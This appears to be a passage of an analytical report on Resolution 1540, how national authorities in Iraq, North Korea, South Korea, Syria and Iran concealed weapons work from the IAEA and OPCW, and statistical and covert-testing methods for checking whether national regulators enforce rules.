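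The resolution's origins add to the objection. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces how an initiative to counter proliferation became a narrower code of conduct that the Council's five permanent members could accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states, and the resolution does not ask them to give up any of these weapons. A government outside the Council could fairly complain that it had no vote on rules its parliament now has to enact, and that the countries with the largest arsenals helped write them.

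Supporters reply that the existing treaties left gaps. Security Council Report notes in its *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) that they do not cover individuals and sub-state groups. The treaties also did not bind states that had stayed out of them, and a new treaty would have had the same weakness, since the countries that worried others most could have declined to join.

The case for the Council's action is strongest for nuclear weapons and for states outside the treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its members to outlaw private nuclear weapons work. The chemical and biological conventions already required their members to stop private people from making such weapons, so for those members the resolution mainly added detail, such as controls on financing and trans-shipment. The Council also tried to reassure treaty members by stating that nothing in the resolution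 changes their rights or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.

How the resolution came about probably helps explain why its oversight is so mild. States that had not agreed to the rules were unlikely to welcome inspectors to enforce them, and some still see the Committee's questions as a possible intrusion. In August 2025 Russia warned against using the resolution as a pretext to interfere in states' internal affairs. At the same meeting Pakistan argued that the groups of supplier countries that coordinate export controls should not become exclusive clubs serving political and commercial interests.

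### Whether the resolution led to new laws

Far more states now report relevant laws than in the first years after 2004. The 1540 Committee (2011) counted 32 countries that reported a legal framework for the manufacture and production of nuclear materials in 2006, 71 in 2009 and more than 120 in 2011. Nearly 90 parliaments are unlikely to have passed nuclear laws in five years. Many of these countries probably had some rules already, perhaps because of their agreements with the IAEA, and the figures rose as governments reported them and the experts learned where to look.

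The evidence is better for biological weapons. De Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, examined the laws themselves and found a clear increase in criminal legislation over 18 years, coinciding with the resolution. The biological convention had been in force since 1975 without an inspectorate to press states to pass laws, so the Council's demand plausibly made a difference. The cause is harder to isolate for chemical weapons laws, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had adopted their own action plan on national legislation in October 2003, six months before the resolution.

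The date of a law alone does not show whether Resolution 1540 prompted it. Bhutan's matrix lists a constitution from 2008, an environmental law from 2007 and a customs law from 2017. All three are later than the resolution, but a country would want a constitution and a customs law anyway.

The contents of the laws are better evidence of the resolution's influence, because laws based on it should include the things it demands and the treaties do not spell out. Walsh and Drobysz found that African laws on biological weapons often concentrate on criminal offences, and that those that cover exports often omit re-export, transit and trans-shipment, all of which the resolution names. UNODA counted six of the eleven ASEAN countries with national export control legislation by March 2026, almost 22 years after the Council made export controls compulsory. The resolution seems to have done more to encourage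 states to make weapons offences a crime, which takes one statute, than to lead them to build licensing systems, which need trained staff and a budget every year.

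## When a national authority is weak, deceived or part of the deception

A good law on accounting for nuclear material or on chemical exports is of little use to other countries if the office that applies it sends false information abroad. Sometimes a laboratory has misled that office, and sometimes a government has used the office to mislead inspectors. Iraq, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Iran all had officials who reported to an international body, yet all five left important nuclear or chemical work unreported.

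### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared the nuclear material at its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad. Most of it was fuel for research reactors. IAEA inspectors came about twice a year, checked the fuel against the accounts and found no sign of diversion.

Iraq was working on several ways to enrich uranium, including using large electromagnets to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits. The Institute for Science and International Security judged that Iraq had been on the verge of secretly acquiring a nuclear capability, and that safeguards could not uncover activities a state chose not to declare.

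Inspectors exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council required it to let them go anywhere and other governments supplied them with intelligence. That June, a team photographed lorries carrying electromagnet equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its agreement in July 1991. A special team then dismantled the programme and set up long-term monitoring, but by the end of 1998 Iraq had blocked the inspections and the inspectors had left. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had not rebuilt its nuclear programme. While the inspectors were away, other governments had no reliable way to check this, and some assumed Iraq was rebuilding it.

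### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but did not do so until 1992 (Carlson, 2020, *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*). It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 g from damaged reactor fuel.

Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant with cloths and took samples of plutonium and waste. Laboratories could work out when the plutonium had been separated because one form of it, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any found later must have formed since. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so roughly 5% of it turns into americium in the first year and 13% or 14% within three years. The samples pointed to several separations on different dates, and the declared plutonium did not match the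 waste.

The samples could not show how much more plutonium North Korea had made. To estimate that, inspectors needed to examine the rest of the waste, and American satellite images suggested that it was at two undeclared sites nearby. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but did not impose sanctions. North Korea left the agency in 1994, after the board suspended most technical aid to the country.

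Under an agreement with the United States that October, North Korea froze its main plutonium facilities. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon until 2002, but Carlson notes that they had no authority to verify anything elsewhere except an unfinished reactor at Taechon. The arrangement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme, which the inspectors had no mandate to look for. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

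### South Korea in 2004

South Korea had a large civil nuclear industry under safeguards and had not declared any enrichment or plutonium separation. In 2004 its government acknowledged that scientists at a state research institute had done both, and said it had not known.

The IAEA reported the quantities to its board that November. In 2000 the scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 g of uranium to an average of 10% and a maximum of 77%. In the early 1980s others had separated about 0.7 g of plutonium. What the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, more than 11,000 times as much. The enrichment level was more worrying than the amount, because 77% is not far below the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer.

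The Additional Protocol, which took effect in South Korea in February 2004, helped reveal the experiments. It required the government to declare nuclear research that the older agreement did not cover, so officials had to ask the institute what it had been doing. The IAEA already had questions, because samples from a disused research reactor had contained traces of plutonium that South Korea's reports did not account for, and the government had declined requests to visit the laser laboratory. The government admitted the experiments more than twenty years after the plutonium work and four years after the laser work.

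It is hard to know how far the institute had deceived the government. The scientists worked for the state, and officials had turned down the visits. But officials may refuse a visit to protect commercial secrets without knowing what else is in the laboratory.

The board expressed serious concern that South Korea had not reported the experiments. It also noted that the quantities were small, that the country was cooperating, and that there was no sign the experiments were continuing. It did not refer the case to the Security Council. Iran, which was under investigation for its own undeclared enrichment, could complain of a double standard. The best defence of the board's leniency is that Iran had hidden a much larger effort for much longer. But a referral would also have embarrassed an American ally, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

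### Syria from 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 have been destroyed, as have all 27 declared production facilities.

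But the declaration left out weapons and places where Syria had made or stored them. From 2014 OPCW experts raised 26 issues with the Syrian National Authority, and they had resolved only seven by May 2026. The United Nations' *Syria’s Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme ‘Cannot Be Considered Accurate’* reports that two of the later issues concerned possible full-scale production at facilities that, according to Syria's declaration, had never operated.

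The National Authority might have seemed cooperative to someone who judged it by its meetings and paperwork. By September 2024 it had held 28 rounds of consultations with the OPCW, although there was a gap of more than two and a half years before the 25th. It handed over more than 1,000 pages of information, after which the OPCW asked it to identify which parts were relevant to its explanations. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted 20 amendments to the declaration by October 2024.

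The clearest evidence against Syria's claim to have given up its whole stock of chemical weapons came from later chemical attacks. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Al-Lataminah in March 2017. If so, Syria must have kept sarin or made more after making that claim.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria could no longer vote in the OPCW, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organization's main bodies. It still had to obey the treaty and accept inspections. The vote publicly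 rebuked Syria but did not produce a complete declaration.

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successors opened sites and archives to the OPCW. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. It had visited over 20 of these by May 2026. In the first weeks of May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. On 15 June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions.

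The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all three measures demanded in 2020 first, but in late May the OPCW recorded that it had completed none. The members had created another route in November 2025 through the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which allowed the Council to decide "taking into account any progress made" and said that this would set no precedent. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, points out that 19 of the 26 issues were still open at the end of June, so restoring Syria's rights did not mean that the OPCW had accepted its declaration as complete.

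In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had confirmed destroyed in Syria since 2014. In November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, they identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's former ally, rejects much of this account. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) quotes the Russian ambassador's "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government and his complaint that the OPCW had dragged the process out for more than a decade.

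### Iran since 2025

Iran declared its main enrichment plants, and before June 2025 IAEA inspectors regularly measured the uranium there. The inspectors had also detected nuclear material at places Iran had never declared. In its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board, the U.S. government linked those places to a secret programme from before 2004 and accused Iran of failing for more than five years to give credible explanations. Environmental samples and foreign intelligence had helped the IAEA decide what to ask.

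On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them later that month. Iran's parliament responded with a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required the country's Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. The law conflicted with the duties of Iran's nuclear officials under the safeguards agreement. It kept inspectors out, although tallies of legislation usually count a new nuclear law as progress.

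In September the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By 19 November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran but none of the attacked sites. Iran had not sent the required report on those sites or the material there, and the agency had been unable to verify the country's enriched uranium for five months. Before the attacks, the stock included an estimated 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

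Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in late September. After the IAEA's board demanded fuller information in November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The questions about its uranium were still unresolved in June 2026.

Iran is reasonably concerned about safety at sites that two countries have bombed. But the longer it keeps inspectors away, the less useful the IAEA's earlier uranium figures become, because someone could have moved the uranium since then.

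### What exposed undeclared activity

Ordinary accounting still had some use in these cases. It gave inspectors in North Korea a detailed claim to test, and would have made it risky for Iraq to remove fuel that the IAEA was counting. But the accounts do not include a secret plant that runs on secretly bought uranium.

Environmental sampling helped because nuclear work leaves tiny particles on walls, floors and equipment that are hard to remove completely, and their composition can show what happened there. But inspectors still have to get close enough to take the samples. In North Korea, they took samples at a declared plant, and the results led them to ask about undeclared sites nearby. They would not have had those results if North Korea had done all its reprocessing at a plant nobody knew about.

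Governments can use their intelligence to give inspectors a location they lack, but those governments may be mistaken or have reasons to exaggerate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA examined documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger and found they were forged. An international body therefore needs to use such intelligence to choose where to look, and then rely on what its own inspectors find.

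In Syria, inspectors got answers after a change of government that they had failed to get in a decade of asking. Similarly, in 1992 the Romanian government that followed Nicolae Ceaușescu's invited the IAEA to carry out a special inspection and revealed that its predecessor had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. New leaders have less to lose by telling the truth because they can blame the old ones. But an international body cannot count on a government being overthrown, and it may have to wait a long time for that to happen.

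All these cases came to light. Nobody knows how many others have stayed secret, so the known cases cannot be used to calculate how often safeguards or chemical inspections detect concealment.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's main response to Iraq and North Korea was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires a state to declare much more than its nuclear material. The state must describe its uranium mines, certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment. A secret enrichment plant needs parts, skilled people and uranium, so its builders would have to hide those as well as the plant itself.

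The protocol also lets inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can take environmental samples, and can ask to do so at locations the state has not declared. If these rules had applied to Iraq in the 1980s, inspectors could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq might have refused, but the refusal itself would have been a warning sign.

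These rights have limits. The protocol does not let the IAEA check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot choose buildings across a country at random. They need a reason to visit an undeclared location, and a state that cannot provide access may offer another way of answering their question. The protocol is in force in more than 140 states, but not in Iran, which never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021.

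The protocol seems to work best in a country like South Korea, whose government did not want to be caught giving a false answer. It makes ministries ask questions they might otherwise not have asked. It also makes concealing a programme harder and discovery more likely when a government is determined to hide one, but such a government can choose not to join.

### Special and challenge inspections

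The IAEA already had a way to seek access to undeclared places. Under the basic safeguards agreement, it can request a special inspection if the state's explanations and routine inspections do not give it enough information. The state has to agree to the extra access, although the board can call on it to act without delay. After North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, requesting one looked like a step towards confrontation. The IAEA has rarely used them since, perhaps because a request implies an accusation and a refusal obliges the board to respond.

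A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention starts only if another member state requests it, names the site and explains its concern. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors see. It has up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after they arrive in the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. Inspectors can monitor the exits before then, but the delay still leaves a lot of time to remove evidence from a laboratory.

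No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria. A government that requested one would have to disclose some of what it knew, and the inspectors might find that the site had already been emptied. The suspected state could then claim to have been cleared, and might also request an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may deter some cheating, but it is difficult to say how much because no state has used it.

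### Penalties and the Security Council

Once inspectors establish a serious problem, governments decide what to do about it. Under the IAEA's Statute, as Carlson and colleagues describe it, the Director General reports non-compliance to the board, which calls on the state to correct it and must inform all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Security Council can impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, authorise force. The three bodies differ in what they can do before that point.

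| Response | IAEA | OPCW | 1540 Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer checking | More inspections within the limits of the agreement | More questions and visits, including special missions | Questions about a state's report |
| Access to an undeclared place | Additional Protocol or special inspection | Challenge inspection at another state's request | Visit by invitation only |
| Loss of rights or benefits | Cuts in technical aid, suspension of membership privileges | Suspension of voting and other rights | None |
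| Referral to the Security Council | Required after a finding of non-compliance | Possible in especially serious cases | No procedure for finding a violation |
| Help | Advice, training and equipment | Help with laws, training and destruction | Matching states with donors |

The penalties an organisation can impose itself are mild. Losing its vote in The Hague did not threaten Assad's government, which was fighting for survival. Other members can add pressure through their own export controls. The United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist* records France's support for a 2023 OPCW decision that urged all states to prevent transfers to Syria of toxic chemicals, their precursors and equipment for making dual-purpose chemicals. These controls could make a new programme harder to supply even if the government never cooperated.

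Security Council sanctions can do much more damage, but any of the five permanent members can veto them. A severe penalty may also reduce what inspectors can see. Iran restricted access further as the pressure on it grew, and North Korea left both the IAEA and the treaty. The IAEA may therefore lose some access when it reports a state, and it loses most where it already had inspectors in place. Letting violations pass would still be a mistake, because other governments would notice that threatening to leave had worked.

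### Why help worked better after Assad

Syria comes closest to a before-and-after test of whether help improves a national authority. Its treaty obligations stayed the same, but the government that took power in December 2024 wanted to find the weapons.

While Assad was in power, the OPCW offered years of expert consultations, which Syria used to supply partial answers. After his fall, the new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and former weapons experts gave interviews. The OPCW is still analysing the documents, but it has concluded that the old government withheld information about the extent of its programme. Better databases or more training would not have prevented this.

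The new government set up a new National Authority in October 2025 and told other members that it had neither the resources nor the expertise to do the job alone. Many sites were dangerous, and people who knew about the programme had fled or were hard to find. The OPCW listed what Syria needed, including equipment to enter sites safely, ways to store and transport chemicals, and training in preserving evidence. Abdulghany reports an estimated €12.3 million in additional needs for 2027. Money and training could help here because the officials receiving them were willing to open the sites.

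Syria had a serious failure despite its good intentions. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW that a military base near Aleppo held 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW advised the National Authority to leave them in place, but agreed to postpone its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

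If the loss had happened under Assad, most governments would have taken it as concealment. The new authorities had given inspectors access to the base and the scrapyard, and they opened an investigation, so a failure to control the army or guard the site seems more likely. This is not certain, because the parts are not enough to establish what was in the cylinders or whether all 75 reached the scrapyard. The OPCW sensibly told every member state about the loss while it continued to help Syria, since it could help without accepting the explanation before the investigation was over.

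The conditions for restoring Syria's rights also had to change. Only a government that knew where its weapons were could meet the 2020 demand to declare them within 90 days. The new government could not declare weapons it had not found, so holding it to the same test would have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy. Relaxing the test may lead another government to hope it can recover its rights before it has answered every question. The OPCW limited that risk by leaving all of Syria's obligations in place and continuing to inspect.

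## Testing whether a national regulator's enforcement works

The usual doubt about national regulators is how many violations they miss, since most are not hiding a weapons programme. This number cannbe estimated from their own records alone, which include only the violations they found. An outside body has to reinspect some of the same firms, obtain records from another source, or stage a violation and see whether the regulator notices.

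### Two ways to count missed violations

Suppose a regulator inspects all 1,000 firms on its register, of which 50 are breaking the rules. It catches 40 of them and passes the remaining 960 firms, including the other 10 violators. The regulator can truthfully report that only about 1% of the firms it passed are violators (10 out of 960), even though it missed 20% of the violators (10 out of 50).

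The regulator quotes its miss rate, the share of passed cases that should have failed. The critic cites the detection rate, the share of violations that the regulator catches, which is 80% here. A miss rate can be low just because violations are rare. A regulator that passed all 1,000 firms without inspecting any of them would have a miss rate of only 5%, but its detection rate would be zero.

### Six methods compared

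The table lists the main methods roughly in order of how much they reveal about actual enforcement.

| Method | What the outside body needs | What it learns | How a regulator could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of laws | The text of the state's laws | Whether the regulator may inspect and punish | Obtain a strict law and leave it unused |
| Questionnaire | Answers from the regulator | Staff, budget, and numbers of inspections and fines | Count phone calls as inspections, or visit only the easiest firms |
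| Peer review | An invitation, and experts from other countries | How officials work and how well they know the job | Show visitors the best office and coach the staff |
| Mirror data | Another party's records of the same events | Events missing from the regulator's files | Obtain the other party's figures and copy them |
| Back-check | A full list of the regulator's cases, and access to the sites | How often the regulator passes a firm it should fail | Leave doubtful firms off the list, or warn the firms chosen |
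| Covert test | Permission to deceive officials without warning them | How the regulator handles a violation that the testers staged | Find out when tests are due and be strict until they end |

A questionnaire is more useful if the outside body follows up on individual cases. A regulator can easily claim that it made 600 inspections last year. But if the outside body then picks 20 of them and asks for the inspectors' notes, a regulator that made up the figure has to invent the notes too, which takes effort and risks mistakes.

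Peer reviewers can notice problems that forms don't cover, such as inspectors who do not know how to use their instruments. The IAEA's ISSAS missions use peer review, but only by invitation. Reviewers may also be lenient with a colleague who will later review their own office. Other international bodies rate national aviation and anti-money-laundering authorities using a mix of documents, questionnaires and expert visits.

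Mirror data come partly from people the regulator does not control, as when the OPCW compares an exporter's figures with an importer's. But many violations, such as a factory dumping waste into a river at night, leave no record with a trading partner or anyone else.

### Re-inspecting firms that the regulator passed

In a back-check, a second inspector examines a case that a first inspector has already judged. Suppose an outside body re-inspects 60 firms picked at random from those the regulator passed and finds nothing wrong. The regulator's miss rate is then unlikely to be high, though it could still be above zero because the sample may have left out the firms that broke the rules.

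If a share p of the passed firms are violators, each random pick has a chance of 1 − p of being clean. The chance that all n picks are clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 60 re-inspections are all clean, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%, which is 3 divided by 60. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 clean re-inspections, and 0.1% would take 3,000. If one of the 60 firms turned out to be a violator, the limit would rise to about 8%.

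Even a limit of 5% would allow up to 48 violators among the 960 firms that the regulator in the example passed. In that case, the regulator would have caught only 40 of 88 violators, or 45%. A sample of 60 would also contain none of the ten violators the regulator actually missed about half the time. Back-checks are therefore most informative where violations are common. For rare but serious violations, the outside body would need a very large sample or a way to sample riskier firms more often.

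The second inspector must also be competent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, says that when a report lists no harmful events, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the second inspector recognises only half of violations, 60 clean re-inspections put the limit at 10% rather than 5%.

A firm that learns the outside body is coming can fix or hide violations beforehand, which makes the regulator look more effective than it is. A firm may also start breaking the rules after the regulator has left, which makes it look as if the regulator missed something. The outside body can reduce both problems by inspecting soon after the regulator does and keeping its choice of firms secret until it arrives.

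### Estimating what two inspectors both missed

Re-inspecting the firms that a regulator passed gives its miss rate. To estimate its detection rate, an outside body can send a second inspector to all the firms, including those the regulator failed, without telling the inspector what the regulator found.

Suppose the regulator finds 40 violations, the second inspector finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second inspector's 30 violations serve as a sample of all violations. The regulator caught 24 of those 30, so its detection rate is about 80%. If its 40 violations are 80% of the total, the total is about 50. Together the inspectors found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different violations, so both missed about four. In general, if the inspectors find a and b violations, with c in common, the estimated total is ab/c.

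Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch has tags.

With numbers this small, the regulator's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The error can be larger when some violations are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 violations, half of them blatant and half subtle, and each inspector finds 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 50 in total, with about 41 in common. The formula gives the regulator a detection rate of 82%, when the true rate is 50%, because both inspectors find mostly the same blatant cases.

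A regulator could inflate its score by sharing its results with the second inspector, since every copied finding adds to the overlap. The score can also be unfairly low, because the overlap shrinks if the second inspector avoids firms that have just paid a fine, or if those firms have stopped breaking the rules by the second visit. The two inspections therefore have to be close together, and the regulator may have to delay its penalties until both are over.

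### When both inspectors use the same list

An outside body draws its sample from a list called the sampling frame. In the examples so far, that list was the regulator's register of 1,000 firms. Suppose another 200 firms never registered, and 60 of them are breaking the rules.

The figures from both tests would stay the same. The regulator would still find 40 violations, the second inspector 30, and both of them 24. The formula would still give a detection rate of 80% and four violations that escaped both inspectors. But there would actually be 110 violators, of whom the regulator would have caught 36%, and 64 would have escaped both inspectors. The 60 clean re-inspections would still put the miss rate below 5%, but only among registered firms. A larger sample from the same register would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct the estimate, because it would still leave out unregistered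 firms.

The second inspector therefore needs a list from another source, such as tax records, electricity connections or a walk around an industrial estate. If she finds 100 firms that way and 83 are on the register, the register covers roughly 83% of all firms. This applies the two-inspector method to lists of firms, with the same weakness. An owner who hides from the regulator probably also hides from the tax office, so true coverage may be lower.

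### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that back-checks can change inspectors' behaviour comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its courts have required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, so the auditors had a reason to please them.

As safeguards, the rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year, required an audit firm to give up a plant after three years in a row, and allowed the state's pollution board to withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when taking the required readings at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

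*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the pollution board. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

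To see how auditors behaved under the old rules, the researchers also back-checked some of those plants near the end. Auditors had reported 7% of them as exceeding the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An outside body could spot such a cluster in a regulator's own data, but plants cleaning up just enough to comply could also produce one, an explanation that the back-checks ruled out here.

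Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, puts the fall at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

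The pollution board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or had the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. An international body that tested only the accuracy of inspections would have recorded a great success in Gujarat, even though many plants went on breaking the law.

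The experiment cannot show which part of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade over time if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

Gujarat's pollution board also had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit, so the researchers had to assemble one. About 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, and the results suggest that especially dirty plants were among those that did not file under the old rules. Back-checks of filed reports would have missed them, so the researchers measured pollution at the end of the experiment both in plants that had filed and in plants that had not.

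Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the board nor the auditors could choose who audited which firm. India's environment ministry (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment but left audit fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address the conflict of interest when a firm pays its auditor. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be few officials to act on an honest audit.

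An international body could not choose or pay a country's inspectors, but it could apply the same ideas to its own reviewers. It could assign them to countries at random, pay them from a common fund rather than let the host country cover their costs, and have other reviewers repeat part of their work.

### Covert tests of radioactive materials licensing

A covert test avoids one difficulty of back-checks because the testers stage the violations themselves, so they know how many there are. If they submit 60 false applications to a licensing office and it approves six, the office misses about 10% of false applications of that kind.

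The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses their use in medicine, industry and research, and has handed part of the job to regulators in most states. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes a test in which the NRC took four weeks to license a fictitious company. A state regulator insisted on visiting a second fictitious company before granting a licence, and GAO withdrew that application.

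The NRC had issued new guidance on screening applicants only months earlier. A reviewer who read it would probably have recorded an improvement. But the guidance made site visits optional, a weakness that the test exposed. After GAO revealed the result, the NRC suspended this licensing until it decided what to change. The NRC (2007) then promised that every new applicant for these materials would receive a visit or have to attend a meeting.

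GAO later used three fictitious companies to test whether the visits worked. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that officials turned down two of them after visiting their premises. In the third case, an official visited but accepted the company's assurances without examining important parts of the business, and GAO obtained a licence. The rule had improved, but one official applied it badly, which a review of the law could not have revealed.

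With one failure in only three tests, the true share of false applications that succeed could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. GAO showed that the failure was possible, which was enough to justify more training for the officials, but it could not show how common it was. The tests also did not cover people who obtain material without applying for a licence, or real companies with friends in the licensing office, which officials may treat more leniently than strangers.

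Finding a weakness also did not ensure that anyone would fix it. The NRC updated its guidance on visits in 2019. NRC staff told GAO in March 2024 that a draft rule to strengthen it further had failed when the commissioners split two to two. In another round of tests, reported in 2022, GAO used fraudulent licences to buy high-risk material, and the suppliers delivered it.

### The consent and powers an international body would need

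To re-check a sample of a national regulator's cases, an international body would need a complete list of them, including those closed without action, and the right to choose the sample itself. Its inspectors would need the power to enter private premises at short notice, take measurements and read records, and national law would have to require companies to let them in. India's 2025 rules give similar powers to auditors on government assignments, and the IAEA's model agreement already allows the agency to re-examine a random sample of national inspectors' findings.

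The parties would also have to agree on what happens to a violator whom the regulator missed. Reporting the firm would give it a reason to obstruct the back-checkers, but keeping quiet could leave a dangerous plant running. In Gujarat, the researchers gave the pollution board only summary results after the first year, so the board could not use them to penalise particular plants. Withholding the names of violators may be acceptable when a plant emits slightly too much smoke, but it is hardly acceptable when a container of plutonium is missing.

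Covert tests require a less common kind of permission. GAO could deceive the NRC because GAO works for Congress, which oversees the agency, and a Senate subcommittee had requested the 2007 test. The NRC did not have to agree to each test or know about it beforehand. The NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* records that GAO submitted its applications in the first half of 2015 and told the agency about the test in October.

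An international body has no legislature backing it, and its staff could face prosecution for submitting false documents to a government office. A state would need to agree to such tests in general, exempt the testers from prosecution and accept that its regulator would not get advance notice of individual tests. A few senior officials outside the regulator would have to know enough to stop a test that became dangerous, although any of them could warn the regulator. The testers would also have to stop before anyone took possession of dangerous material without being able to keep it safe.

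Governments have some legitimate reasons to refuse these measures. Foreign inspectors could steal trade secrets or pass what they learned to an intelligence service. Publishing a failure could show criminals which office to approach, and GAO kept some details of its latest tests for a restricted report. Regulators may also dispute how much a failure matters. In 2007 the NRC replied that the materials GAO could have bought posed only a small risk.

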